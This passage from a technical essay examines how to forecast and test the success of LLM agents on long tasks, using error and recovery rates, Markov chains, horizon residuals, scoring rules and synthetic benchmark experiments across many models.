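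Even this substitution is rough. Li and Cai count erroneous steps, so an uncorrected mistake that spoils five steps counts five times. Duan and colleagues count an error as unrecovered if the run ends before the agent repairs it, although the agent might have done so in a longer run.

The rates per run are the least suitable for forecasting because they depend on how many errors a run contains. On BFCL-v3, one of the two benchmarks that Li and Cai used, the agent corrected 19.2% of erroneous steps and fully repaired 18.0% of the runs that had errors. On τ²-bench, the other benchmark, it corrected a similar 17.5% of erroneous steps but fully repaired only 3.4% of the runs that had errors. Errors were much more frequent on τ²-bench (28.7% of steps, against 16.3%), so a typical run probably had more of them to correct. A longer task would also give the agent more errors to correct in each run.

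Both rates also depend on how an error is defined. *Locating Hidden Failures* counts a step as an error only if it changes something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and leads the task away from a solution. A looser definition would include many small slips that agents repair immediately, which would raise both *q* and *r*. Taking the two rates from sources that define errors differently can therefore produce a forecast that doesn't match any real agent.

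An agent's recovery rate can differ from the rate at which it notices its mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, agents never detected the mistake in 38.5% of runs. Software engineering agents often missed their mistakes but recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed them. Agents working in a terminal tended to notice the error but fail to recover. A recovery rate measured on tasks with good automatic tests may therefore be far too high for tasks without them.

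A single constant *r* also fits the recovery times in Duan and colleagues' data poorly. The median recovery on desktop tasks took two steps, but the longest took 78. With a constant rate and a median of two steps, the chance of a recovery taking that long would be less than one in a hundred billion. Some errors must be much harder to escape than others, and ten-step runs mostly record the easy ones.

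The recovery rate may also change during a run. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Another possible explanation is that the same-type errors were easier, since they were of a type the agent had already managed to fix.

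The recovery rate differs between models, so a tester has to measure it again for each new one. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%.

The information an agent is shown can matter even more than the choice of model. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-8B on tasks that required 16 operations on data tables. One version was trained on a full view, with the contents of every table produced so far, and the other on a compact view, with only the contents needed for the next correct action. The researchers started each run after four correct operations, made the same invalid call on the model's behalf, and let it continue with 27 calls left.

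The version trained on the compact view finished 49 of 50 tasks in that view and none of 50 in the full view. The version trained on the full view finished all 50 in both views. Every run began with the same error and the same number of remaining calls, so these factors cannot explain the difference.

The compact-trained version finished none of the 50 tasks in the full view even without an inserted error, so the result is less specific to recovery than it looks. The experiment also covers only one pair of trained models and one kind of error, which left the tables undamaged. The compact view partly reveals the next action by showing which table that action needs. Still, the same model, after the same mistake, went from almost always recovering to never recovering when the display changed.

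Displays often change during a long run, even if nobody intends it. In the full view, each operation adds another table, so the display is much longer at step 15 than at step 5. Some agent software also summarizes or deletes old history once a run passes a certain length, so rates measured before that point come from a model working with different information. To measure the rates under the display the agent will have late in a task, a tester could start short runs from states saved at that stage, as Nie and colleagues did after the fourth operation.

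## Setting up a fair test on longer tasks and scoring it

Testing a forecast for long tasks requires running those tasks. Any choice left open until the results arrive, such as which tasks count as long, which runs to drop, or which models to report, can make the forecast look better or worse than it was. Peng and colleagues checked nine published evaluations against a procedure much like the one below and found that none followed all of it.

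### Before the first long run

The tester first fixes the agent's full configuration, which includes the model, prompt, tools and memory, the software that runs them, and the limits on steps, tokens, time and retries. If an agent gets 50 steps for each of four stages tested separately, it gets 200 steps in all, so a full run capped at 100 may fail only because it has fewer steps. Peng and colleagues recommend running the comparison twice where possible, once with the same allowance per stage and once with the same total.

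Next, the evaluator assigns each task a length before the agent attempts it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) criticizes benchmarks for defining length inconsistently. According to Peng and colleagues, it measures length as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need. Finding that number takes an expert demonstration or a formal specification of the task, so counting stages is often easier. However, a stage count doesn't show how the stages depend on each other. A hundred independent renames count as a hundred stages, while moving a database schema, its storage code, its interface and its client counts as only four, even though each depends on the one before. Peng and colleagues would record both the number of stages and the depth of the longest dependent chain.

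The work should also be equally difficult at every length. Peng and colleagues recommend judging difficulty by the agent's measured success on individual stages, since a refactor can be easy when a failing test identifies the fault and hard when feedback comes only at the end. Khanal and colleagues tested ten models on tasks that were not matched this way. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones, probably because the very long tasks were easier for their length. A forecast based on fixed error rates could not have predicted that rise.

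The tester then fits the model on short tasks only, using the same success check as for the long tasks. The tester also needs to audit that check. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a judge disagreed with hand-written checks in 1.4% of cases and with tests inherited from old code changes in 32.4%. If a check made errors at the higher rate, the result could differ from the forecast even if the agent performed as predicted.

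When tasks differ, the tester should forecast each one separately and average the forecasts. Averaging the rates first can give a very different answer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a mean success rate of 0.61 per step for nine language models on synthetic tasks, and projects 42% success at 8 steps. Applying the mean rate to all 8 steps gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The most likely explanation is that the projection averages separate forecasts, and the models and tasks with near-perfect rates raise that average.

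The last step before the long runs is to publish the forecast with its interval, the forecasts of any rival models, and the result that would count against each. In the worked data set, the chain's forecast survival at 100 steps was 65%, with an interval from 41% to 82%. An observed rate of 50% would be no evidence against the chain, which is better to know before paying for the runs.

The comparisons also need to be named in advance, because anyone choosing examples from Khanal and colleagues' results afterwards could argue that the forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic. They forecast each model's success on longer tasks by raising its short-task success rate to a power. The forecast was too optimistic for Qwen3 30B on long tasks (33.0% forecast, 22.2% observed) and for Mistral Nemo on medium tasks (28.6% forecast, 12.1% observed). But the same calculation on the ten-model average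 was too pessimistic for long tasks, giving 34% when the observed average was 50.5%. Averaging the success rates before raising them to a power makes the 34% figure rough, but is unlikely to account for a gap of 16 points.

An earlier finding can also fail to reappear when the comparisons are fixed before new data are collected. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) fitted small statistical models to groups of language-model agents that influence each other's opinions. In earlier tests, adding past opinions to the statistical model had opposite effects on the forecasts for two language models. Itkin then fixed the predictors and the main comparisons before collecting responses to 24 new statements, and this difference did not reappear in forecasts made from the start of a run.

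### Rolling tests

A *rolling test* checks the model's forecasts at several held-out lengths, because the result at any one length may not hold at others. The tester fits the model to tasks of up to 8 required steps, forecasts success at 16, and runs the 16-step tasks. The tester then adds those results to the data, refits the model, and forecasts success at 32.

In one of Mittal's tasks, the agent has to follow a hidden chain of links, and it learns where each link leads only by inspecting the previous one. Each link is one required step. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, succeeded every time at 2 and 4 steps, 87% of the time at 8 and 13% of the time at 16. As a small example, the calculation below fits the product rule to the shorter lengths and forecasts the success rate at the next one. It assumes 15 runs at each length because the reported rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth.

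| Lengths used in fitting | Length forecast | Forecast success (95% interval) | Observed success | Horizon residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 steps | 8 steps | 100% (74% to 100%) | 87% | 0.14 |
| 2, 4 and 8 steps | 16 steps | 85% (58% to 95%) | 13% | 1.86 |

The 8-step forecast passes because the observed rate lies well inside its interval. The 16-step forecast fails badly, because two successes in 15 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 40%, still far below the bottom of its interval. Testing only up to 8 steps would have given no reason to doubt the product rule.

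Each forecast in this example has an extrapolation ratio of only 2. Passing a series of these tests is weak support for forecasting 500 steps from 10, a ratio of 50, because refitting after each round hides errors that would otherwise build up. Keeping the original fit as well, and scoring it at every later length, makes those errors visible. If the fit's only error is a slightly wrong hazard, its residual will roughly double whenever the length doubles. Itkin similarly compared models frozen after short runs with models refitted on longer ones, and warned that results at nested lengths are not independent tests. This is also true of rolling tests, since an unlucky batch of 8-step runs affects the forecasts for both 16 and 32 steps.

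### Why a random split does not test this

A common test of a statistical model is to fit it to a random half of the data and check it on the other half. This can show whether the model has mistaken noise for a pattern, but it cannot show whether the pattern continues at greater lengths, because both halves contain the same lengths. For the earlier agent that meets easy and hard tasks equally often, a product rule fitted to half of the 10-step runs would predict the other half almost perfectly and still be badly wrong at 500 steps.

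For the main validation in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a simulator produced 400 runs for each of seven agent designs. The paper's software, TraceToChain, groups the steps of recorded runs into states and fits a chain to them. It used a random 200 of each design's runs for fitting and kept the other 200 for the test. The test compared the share of runs that had succeeded by each step from 0 to 50 with the share the fitted chain predicted. The largest gap for any design was 0.053, and the median of the seven designs' largest gaps was 0.048.

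These errors are small, since even the true curve would typically miss a fresh sample of 200 runs by several percentage points at its worst point. But the simulated runs came from a Markov chain, with some noise added to the features given to TraceToChain, and the same chain produced both halves. The result therefore shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when there is one. The data sets are named after real designs such as ReAct and AutoGPT, which makes it easy to overinterpret the result, but the paper states that the test does not prove real runs are Markov. The range from 0 to 50 steps covers different step budgets for the same tasks, so even a similar result on real runs would not show how well the method predicts success on longer tasks.

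Another experiment in the paper is more useful to a tester because it deliberately breaks the Markov assumption. It used 15 sets of runs from *second-order* chains, in which the next state depends on the last two states. TraceToChain fitted an ordinary chain to each set and applied two checks. The *first-passage test*, which compares how many steps successful runs took with how many the chain predicts, rejected none of the 15 chains. The other check used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. A second-order model scored better in all 15 cases, by more than 1,300 points. On 30 sets of runs from true first-order chains, the two checks together raised no false alarms.

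A chain can thus reproduce the timing of success while being wrong about how runs move from state to state, and a tester who looked only at success curves would miss the fault. Those 15 chains still predicted well when runs succeed, so an AIC rejection alone does not mean that a forecast will be poor, but it is a reason to expect trouble when the task changes.

### Checking the chain at longer lags

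Researchers who simulate molecules faced a similar problem years earlier, because a protein may take far longer to fold than is practical to simulate in one run. In *Long-time protein folding dynamics from short-time molecular dynamics simulations*, Chodera, Swope and colleagues (2006) counted transitions between a molecule's states in short simulations and computed its long-run behavior from the counts. Noé, Schütte and colleagues (2009) applied the idea to a small protein domain in *Constructing the equilibrium ensemble of folding pathways from short off-equilibrium simulations*. Its folding time was about a hundred times the length of any single simulation, and the results agreed well with laboratory measurements. Those measurements were an independent check because they did not come from the short simulations, and long runs serve the same purpose for agents.

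The field also has a standard check that needs no new data, the *Chapman–Kolmogorov test*. Let *T*(1) be the table of transition probabilities over one step and *T*(*k*) the table over *k* steps, each counted directly from the records. If the chain is right, then

*T*(*k*) ≈ *T*(1)ᵏ.

The interval between the two observations is called the *lag*, and the shorter lag in the test can span more than one step. Prinz, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Markov models of molecular kinetics*, recommend tracking the probability of being in a few chosen states, because individual cells of a large table are too noisy. They also test every lag that the data allow, since comparing one lag with its double can miss small errors that grow later. In one of their examples, a particle moves between two wells. A two-state model gave spurious results when fitted at a lag of 100 time steps but good ones at 500. A six-state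 model was already within the error bars at a lag of 100. A chain that fails the test may therefore need a longer lag, or more states where it has lumped different things together.

No Markov chain will pass the test exactly. *VAMPnets* (2017) points out that any Markov model of a molecule is approximate, so the equation only needs to hold within statistical uncertainty. With enough data, even a useful chain will fail, and the size of the gap is then more informative than whether the chain passes. The usual test assumes a system in a steady state, whereas an agent's runs start with no errors and end in success or failure. *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) describes a version for systems out of equilibrium, which is closer to the agent's case.

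Suppose an agent in error has a 25% chance of recovering at the next step and a 5% chance of failing for good, as in the worked example. The chain predicts that 65% of runs now in error will be clean five steps later. But suppose half the recorded error steps come from slips, which have a 45% chance of recovery at each step, and half come from deep mistakes, which have a 5% chance. The one-step table would look the same because the average is still 25%, but only about 51% of the runs would be clean after five steps, because the slips are soon repaired and the deep mistakes remain. The test can detect this difference, although 200 ten-step runs would contain only about 60 starting points for it, many of them from the same run.

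Figures from real agents allow a similar rough check. *SkillHorizon* (2026) reports how often agents repaired a failed goal within three further checks of it and within seven. On its smallest workloads, agents repaired 84.4% of failed goals within three checks and 87.9% within seven. If the chance of recovery were the same at every check, 84.4% within three would imply 98.7% within seven. On the largest workloads, the shares were 69.6% and 73.0%, whereas a constant chance would imply 93.8% within seven. Some runs may have ended before a seventh check, which would lower the observed figures, but a constant recovery rate looks wrong at both sizes.

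The fall from 84.4% to 69.6% is a separate problem, and no test on the small workloads could have revealed it. The Chapman–Kolmogorov test compares a model with the records that produced it, so it can't check predictions beyond what those records cover. *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields* reports that transition rates estimated over 5 picoseconds reproduced the movement of lithium ions at lags up to 128 times as long, with an error of about 15%. The simulations used to estimate those rates ran for about 10 nanoseconds, some 16 times the longest lag tested, so the fitting data already contained the long-lag behavior and the result is not a 128-fold extrapolation. Models built from simulations of only 100 picoseconds had much larger errors.

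### The horizon residual, stage by stage

The horizon residual measures how far, and in which direction, the forecast missed the results of the long runs. Peng and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that has to make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when starting from a correct checkpoint. The forecast success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. If 10% of full runs succeed, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41 *nats*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. This means the forecast was about four times the observed success rate.

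If the full runs are scored at the same stages, the residual is the sum of one term per stage, ln(*c*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ). Here *c*ᵢ is the success rate at stage *i* from a checkpoint, and *f*ᵢ is the rate at the same stage in full runs that have passed every earlier stage. Peng and colleagues suppose that the terms for the four repairs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The table also gives the success rates that these terms imply, and the number of runs each rate is based on if the tester makes 50 full runs.

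| Repair | From a checkpoint | In full runs | Term | Full runs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 | 50 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 33 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 | 16 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 | 7 |

Most of the shortfall appears at the second and third repairs, but its cause may lie earlier, for example in a careless first edit that passed its own test. The estimates also become less reliable further down the table, since only seven runs reach the last repair.

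The uncertainty of the whole residual is easy to approximate. With *m*ᵢ checkpoint runs at stage *i*, and *m*₀ full runs of which a share *P* succeed, the variance is roughly

Σ (1 − *c*ᵢ)/(*m*ᵢ*c*ᵢ) + (1 − *P*)/(*m*₀*P*).

With 50 checkpoint runs per stage and 50 full runs, the four stages each contribute 0.005 to the variance and the full runs contribute 0.18. The total variance of 0.20 gives a standard error of about 0.45, and the 95% interval for the residual runs from about 0.5 to 2.3. The forecast was almost certainly too high, but the factor could be anything from 1.7 to 10. Because nine-tenths of the variance comes from the full runs, quadrupling the number of checkpoint runs would hardly reduce the standard error, while quadrupling the number of full runs would reduce it to 0.25.

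The formula treats all runs as independent. When checkpoint runs and full runs share tasks, the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. This alone would make the formula overstate the variance, not understate it as Peng and colleagues warn, because the residual is a difference of two logarithms and a difference varies less when its parts move together. The formula can still understate the variance if shared tasks make the stage estimates move with each other, or because it counts repeated runs of one task as separate evidence. Peng and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks, which accounts for all these effects.

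The residual is infinite when no full run succeeds, but the rule of three still gives a lower bound. If none of 50 runs succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 6%, which puts the residual against a forecast of 41% at 1.9 or more. The same 50 failures are very weak evidence against a forecast of 1%, because an agent that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 50 runs 60% of the time.

A residual is also specific to one choice of stages and checkpoints. Starting each stage with an empty history tests something different from starting it with the history a long run would have accumulated, and telling the agent what the stage is for may do part of its work for it. Results from the software benchmarks ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone suggest that the starting state can change scores a great deal. Peng and colleagues therefore propose computing the residual under several reasonable choices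 declared in advance, and calling its sign robust only if it is the same under all of them. For tasks with retries or recovery, they replace the product of stage rates with a simulation of how runs move between states. The three-state chain is a small model of this type, and its forecast can replace the product in the residual.

### Choosing between models

The residual is less suitable for ranking models because positive and negative residuals cancel when averaged, so a model with large errors in both directions can end up near zero. The *Brier score* and the *log score* avoid this. For each run, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, and both are *proper*, which means that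 a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

The table compares the measures for three misses. Each score is the excess over what a perfect forecast would have received on average.

| Forecast success | Observed success | Horizon residual | Excess Brier score | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 10% | 1.41 | 0.096 | 0.24 |
| 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.41 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
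| 99% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.14 |

Both forecasts in the top two rows were about four times too high, so their residuals are the same, but the Brier score barely penalizes the miss at 4.1%. The Brier score is therefore a poor guide at task lengths where success is rare. In the bottom row, the agent failed ten times as often as forecast. The residual barely reflects this because it compares successes, but the log score penalizes it heavily. A bank that wants to know how often refunds will go wrong should use the log score or compute the residual on failures.

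These scores should be applied to predictions of success on the held-out lengths, not to the chain's predictions of the next state at each step. There are many next-state predictions to score, but Itkin shows that a model with a better log score on individual updates can still forecast the group's behavior worse, because in a long forecast the model has to work from its own earlier predictions.

A score means little without other forecasts to compare it with. The simplest is the product rule with the measured error rate, and if the chain cannot beat it, modeling recovery has not improved the forecast. The next is the product rule with its rate fitted to success on short tasks. This is harder to beat than it looks, because the chain's own forecast for *n* required steps, *g*ⁿ, has the same form, so the chain can do better only with a better estimate of *g*. A tester who ran 200 ten-step tasks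 of the worked example to completion would see about ten failures, while the chain's forecast is based on only six fatal failures. The fitted product rule might well forecast more accurately, and it needs no step labels. The comparison should also include the Weibull curve, whose hazard can rise or fall with length, and the log-logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall as a power of length.

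All the competing models should be fitted to the same short tasks and scored on the same held-out tasks. Mittal compared three curve shapes by AIC and found that constant decay per step scored best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. That comparison measures fit at lengths already in the data, and a curve that fits best there can still forecast badly. Simple models can also forecast better than elaborate ones. Itkin fitted a two-state model to the first three rounds of discussion among Qwen agents, and it forecast the remaining rounds better than an adjusted model that tracked each agent's neighbors.

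## Testing forecasts on synthetic tasks whose length can be set

A synthetic task can repeat the same operation any number of times, so longer versions need not contain harder steps, and a program can check every answer exactly. If constant error and recovery rates can predict success on any long tasks, they should do so on these. In most experiments so far they have not, usually because the models did worse on long tasks than their results on short ones implied.

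### Doubling the length of a tool-use task

Under the product rule, doubling a task's length squares its success rate. Mittal provides data for testing this on nine language models, six of them open models with 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters. Mittal analyzed 10,664 runs on four kinds of task. In three of them, which have up to 32 steps, the model receives operations one at a time and has to keep account balances, follow a variable through reassignments, or edit a short string. The fourth, the hidden chain of links, stops at 16 steps because the budget for model calls ran out.

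The table squares each model's success rate at 4 links to forecast its rate at 8, and the rate at 8 to forecast 16.

| Model | 8 links, forecast | 8 links, observed | 16 links, forecast | 16 links, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% | 13% | 2% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 7% | 0.5% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
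| Claude-3-Haiku | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86% | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 45% | 27% |

At 8 links, the forecast was too high for seven of the eight models that ever succeeded. At 16 links, it was too high for all three models that still succeeded more than half the time at 8 links. The horizon residual is about 1.7 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3. For Llama-3.3-70B it is infinite, and the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 0.8.

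Each cell probably has only 15 runs, so DeepSeek-V3's result is compatible with squaring its score at 8 links. The results for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are not, since luck in both cells would produce gaps that large only about three times in a thousand. Luck probably explains some of the general pattern, because a lucky score at 8 links makes the forecast too high, and an unlucky one makes it too low.

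No constant error rate fits Qwen2.5-7B's results. It succeeded every time at 2 links, 7% of the time at 4 and 33% at 16. The drop from 100% to 7% is too large to be chance, though the rise from 7% to 33% could be. Mittal's summary of the table lists eight of the nine models with perfect or near-perfect scores at 2 links, but the table shows only seven.

Most of these models date from 2024, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The interface may also have caused part of the collapse. In 21% of all runs, the model wrote at least one output that the software could not read as a valid action, and this happened more often on longer tasks. A fixed limit on tool calls could also make longer chains fail, so a tester would want to rule that out before attributing the collapse to the error rate.

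### When a constant rate fits best

Despite these misses, constant decay per step usually fit best in Mittal's comparison of curve shapes. The only alternatives were a straight line and a sudden threshold, so the comparison could not detect a success rate that falls gradually but faster and faster. A constant rate also perfectly fits a model that always fails, as Llama-3.2-1B does on the chain, but that fit is no evidence about longer tasks.

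In the pooled results for the other three tasks, success fell more slowly with length than a constant error rate predicts, the opposite of the result on the chain. When the models received one operation per turn with the full history, the logarithm of their odds of success fell by 0.44 with each doubling of length. Under any single constant rate, it would fall by at least 0.69, because doubling the length squares the success rate *p*, which divides the odds by (1 + *p*)/*p*, a factor of at least 2. The likely reason for the slower fall is that the pooled curve mixes models and tasks with very different error rates.

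The same mixing probably explains why Mittal's projections for real benchmarks are far higher than the mean rate of 0.61 per step implies. A single rate would have to be 0.90 to give the projected 42% success at 8 steps, and 0.986 to give the projected 24% at 100 steps. Mittal does not explain the averaging.

If the projections average separate forecasts for each model and task, some model-task combinations must have rates above 0.99, because otherwise a mean rate of 0.61 could not give an average of 24% at 100 steps. Runs of at most 32 steps contain few failures at such high rates, so the estimates that most affect the projection are also the least certain. Most combinations would be close to zero at 100 steps and a minority would be much higher, so the 24% does not describe a typical agent.

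### Accuracy that falls faster than a constant rate allows

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, measured the shape of the decline more closely, with stronger models and usually 100 problems at each length. They tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, all without tools. The models replaced each letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet, added long integers, or multiplied strings of Pauli operators, which are small matrices from quantum mechanics. These strings are multiplied position by position, with a shared phase factor carried through the whole calculation. Length is the number of letters, digits or operators in one written answer, and an answer counts as correct only if every position is right.

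If an agent's rates are constant, the logarithm of its success rate should fall in a straight line as tasks get longer. Hou and colleagues fitted 19 combinations of model and task and rejected the straight line in all of them, because the logarithm fell faster and faster. A mix of easy and hard problems with constant rates cannot cause this, since mixing makes the line flatten out.

They described the decline with the formula

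success at length *n* = exp(−*β*₀ *n* *α*ⁿ⁻¹).

Here *β*₀ is the error rate for a single position, and *α* is an *accumulation factor* that raises the rate as the answer gets longer. If *α* is 1, the formula becomes the product rule. Fitted values of *α* ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Even an *α* of 1.01 makes the error rate per position 2.7 times as high in a 100-position answer as in a one-position answer.

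The effect on a forecast depends on how sharply the curve bends. Let *L* be the length at which a model gets half its answers right. *L* ranged from 7 to 344 positions. The table shows what a tester would forecast by measuring success at half of *L* and applying the product rule, for the gentlest and sharpest of the fitted curves.

| | Gentlest curve | Sharpest curve |
|---|---|---|
| Success at half of *L* | 73% | 89% |
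| Product-rule forecast at *L* | 54% | 79% |
| Fitted curve at *L* | 50% | 50% |
| Product-rule forecast at twice *L* | 29% | 62% |
| Fitted curve at twice *L* | 18% | 0.0007% |

A tester would need hundreds of runs to notice the error at *L* on the gentlest curve. On the sharpest curve, the model with the better score on short answers has almost no chance of success at twice *L*, although the product rule gives it a 62% chance.

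Hou and colleagues compared their accumulation formula with three other bending curves that could replace the product rule: a quadratic, a stretched exponential and a logistic. They scored each on the fitted data and also by leaving out one length at a time and predicting it from the others. No formula was clearly best, although the stretched exponential scored best on the fitted data in 14 of the 19 cases and the accumulation formula in three. The four formulas' estimates of *L* were typically within 6% of each other.

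Leaving out one length is a weaker test than forecasting beyond the data, because most omitted lengths lie between measured ones. Formulas that agree near *L* can differ widely at longer lengths. For example, a logistic and a stretched exponential can match a moderately sharp accumulation curve in both the length at which success reaches 50% and the distance over which it falls from 80% to 20%. At twice *L*, the three curves give between 5% and 8%. At three times *L*, the accumulation formula gives 0.003% and the other two give about 0.5%.

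The product rule worked better when Hou and colleagues split a Pauli problem into two or three pieces and prompted the model separately for each. The measured rate of getting every piece right was 3% to 6% above the forecast for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% to 31% below it for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Splitting a problem into two raised Pro's *L* from about 80 positions to 136, although the total number of multiplications stayed the same.

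The amount of work alone therefore cannot explain Pro's collapse on undivided problems. Doing all the work in one answer made errors more likely, but we can't tell why from this experiment, because separate prompts both remove earlier errors from view and give the model a new opportunity to reason about each piece. Success rates for whole answers also don't show where the errors occur. The error rate might rise toward the end of a long answer, or it might be higher from the start because the problem is longer.

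### Error rates within a run

Locating the errors requires scoring each step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, so the only difficulty is repeating these steps correctly. The main experiment tested four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma 3, with 100 runs per model and no reasoning before the answer.

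All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% would have. However, one turn is too short a test for forecasting 15, because the forecast depends heavily on what "nearly perfect" means. If all 100 first turns were right, the true accuracy could still be as low as 97%, which gives 63% at 15 turns. If 97 were right, it could be about 92%, which gives 29%, and the observed drop would not be surprising.

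Accuracy on later turns is better evidence. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not make every later turn count as an error. Accuracy still fell as the run went on. Even models that did the task perfectly for 100 turns became less accurate when the researchers made it longer.

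Mittal's evidence of a rising error rate is less convincing. In long runs, mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. But accuracy did not recover after a run's first error, so the average evidently includes steps that were wrong because of earlier mistakes. Such an average falls even if the rate of new errors is constant. For example, an agent that has a 3% chance of making its first error at each step, and never recovers, would average 85% accuracy in the first third of a 30-step task and 46% in the last third.

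Mittal also found that the first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run. If the error rate were constant and about 88% of the runs contained an error, the average first error would come at that point. If the rate were rising, we would expect the first error to come later. Neither figure rules out a rising rate, but the collapse on the 16-link chain is stronger evidence for one.

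Serval (2026) separated the kinds of error in a 400-step task in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. At each step, Qwen3-8B received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had seen, repeat the code in capitals and add the numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines, with the model's reasoning mode off.

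On the first machine, 7 of the 20 runs made an error about duplicates in the first 200 steps. The other 65% did not, and squaring that share gives a forecast that 42% of runs will reach step 400 without such an error. Only one run (5%) did, so the horizon residual is about 2.1. The hazard was 0.0019 per step before step 200 and 0.011 after it. Results on the second machine were almost the same.

Part of this forecast error came from the task's design. Codes repeat after 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps, and the longest gap cannot occur before step 300. At gaps of 5 and 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so there is no sign that it became less reliable on equally hard decisions. In the second half, it also missed 20 of 80 repeats at a gap of 150 steps and reported 39 new codes as duplicates, up from one in the first half. A forecast based on the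 first 200 steps had almost no information about either kind of error. Even a synthetic task can therefore get harder as it gets longer, for example because the model has more to remember.

Larger models made fewer duplicate errors late in the run, and the largest, Qwen3-32B, did better than a constant-rate forecast. Counting errors of any kind, 5 of its 20 runs had failed within 25 steps. If that failure rate had continued, about 1% of runs would have reached step 400 without an error, but six of them (30%) did. This could happen if some runs are much more error-prone than others from the start. Serval treats the finding cautiously because it remained statistically significant under only the weaker of two corrections for multiple comparisons.

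### Mistakes that stay in the history

Sinha and colleagues tested for self-conditioning by replacing the model's previous answers with invented ones, varying the share that were wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. Because they always measured at the same turn, any difference in accuracy had to come from the content of the history.

Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history alone reduced accuracy. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors. Greater size had largely removed the harm from a long history over 100 turns, but it had not removed self-conditioning.

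This is a problem for any forecast from short runs. In a short run, the model has few earlier mistakes in its history, so the tester measures *q* under favorable conditions. In a long run, mistakes remain in the text even after the model has corrected its total, but the three-state chain treats a corrected run as clean.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to do it. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues inspected the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to those answers. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. Constant rates may therefore be a better approximation for reasoning models, although stable accuracy at turn 100 does not show that accuracy would remain stable to turn 1,000.

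Reasoning also changes the rates. When the models received all the words in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed with only four if it had to answer directly, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, could add more than 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. Rates measured with reasoning off are therefore no use for forecasting the same system with reasoning on.

Self-conditioning probably cannot explain every rise in the error rate. Serval recalculated the hazard of duplicate errors using only steps before a run's first error of any kind, when the agent had no earlier mistakes to imitate. On the first machine the hazard still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. This result rests on only eight errors, and Serval chose the analysis after seeing the data.

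Serval measured recovery with a record counter. The model made no counting errors in 16,000 steps across the two machines, so there were no natural recoveries to measure. Serval therefore raised the count in the model's answer by 10 at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the count was still too high by 10 after 16 to 20 more steps. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs were right again within two steps. The recovery rate for the same error in the same model was thus near zero without the correct count in the messages and at least one half with it.

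### More steps or more text

Longer runs normally contain both more steps and more text, and forecasters need to know which of them raises the error rate. Mittal compared the normal version of the three streamed tasks with one in which the model saw only recent history and a short record of the current state. With this shortened context, the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 with each doubling of task length, compared with 0.44 normally. When all the operations were sent in a single message, the drop was 0.40. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

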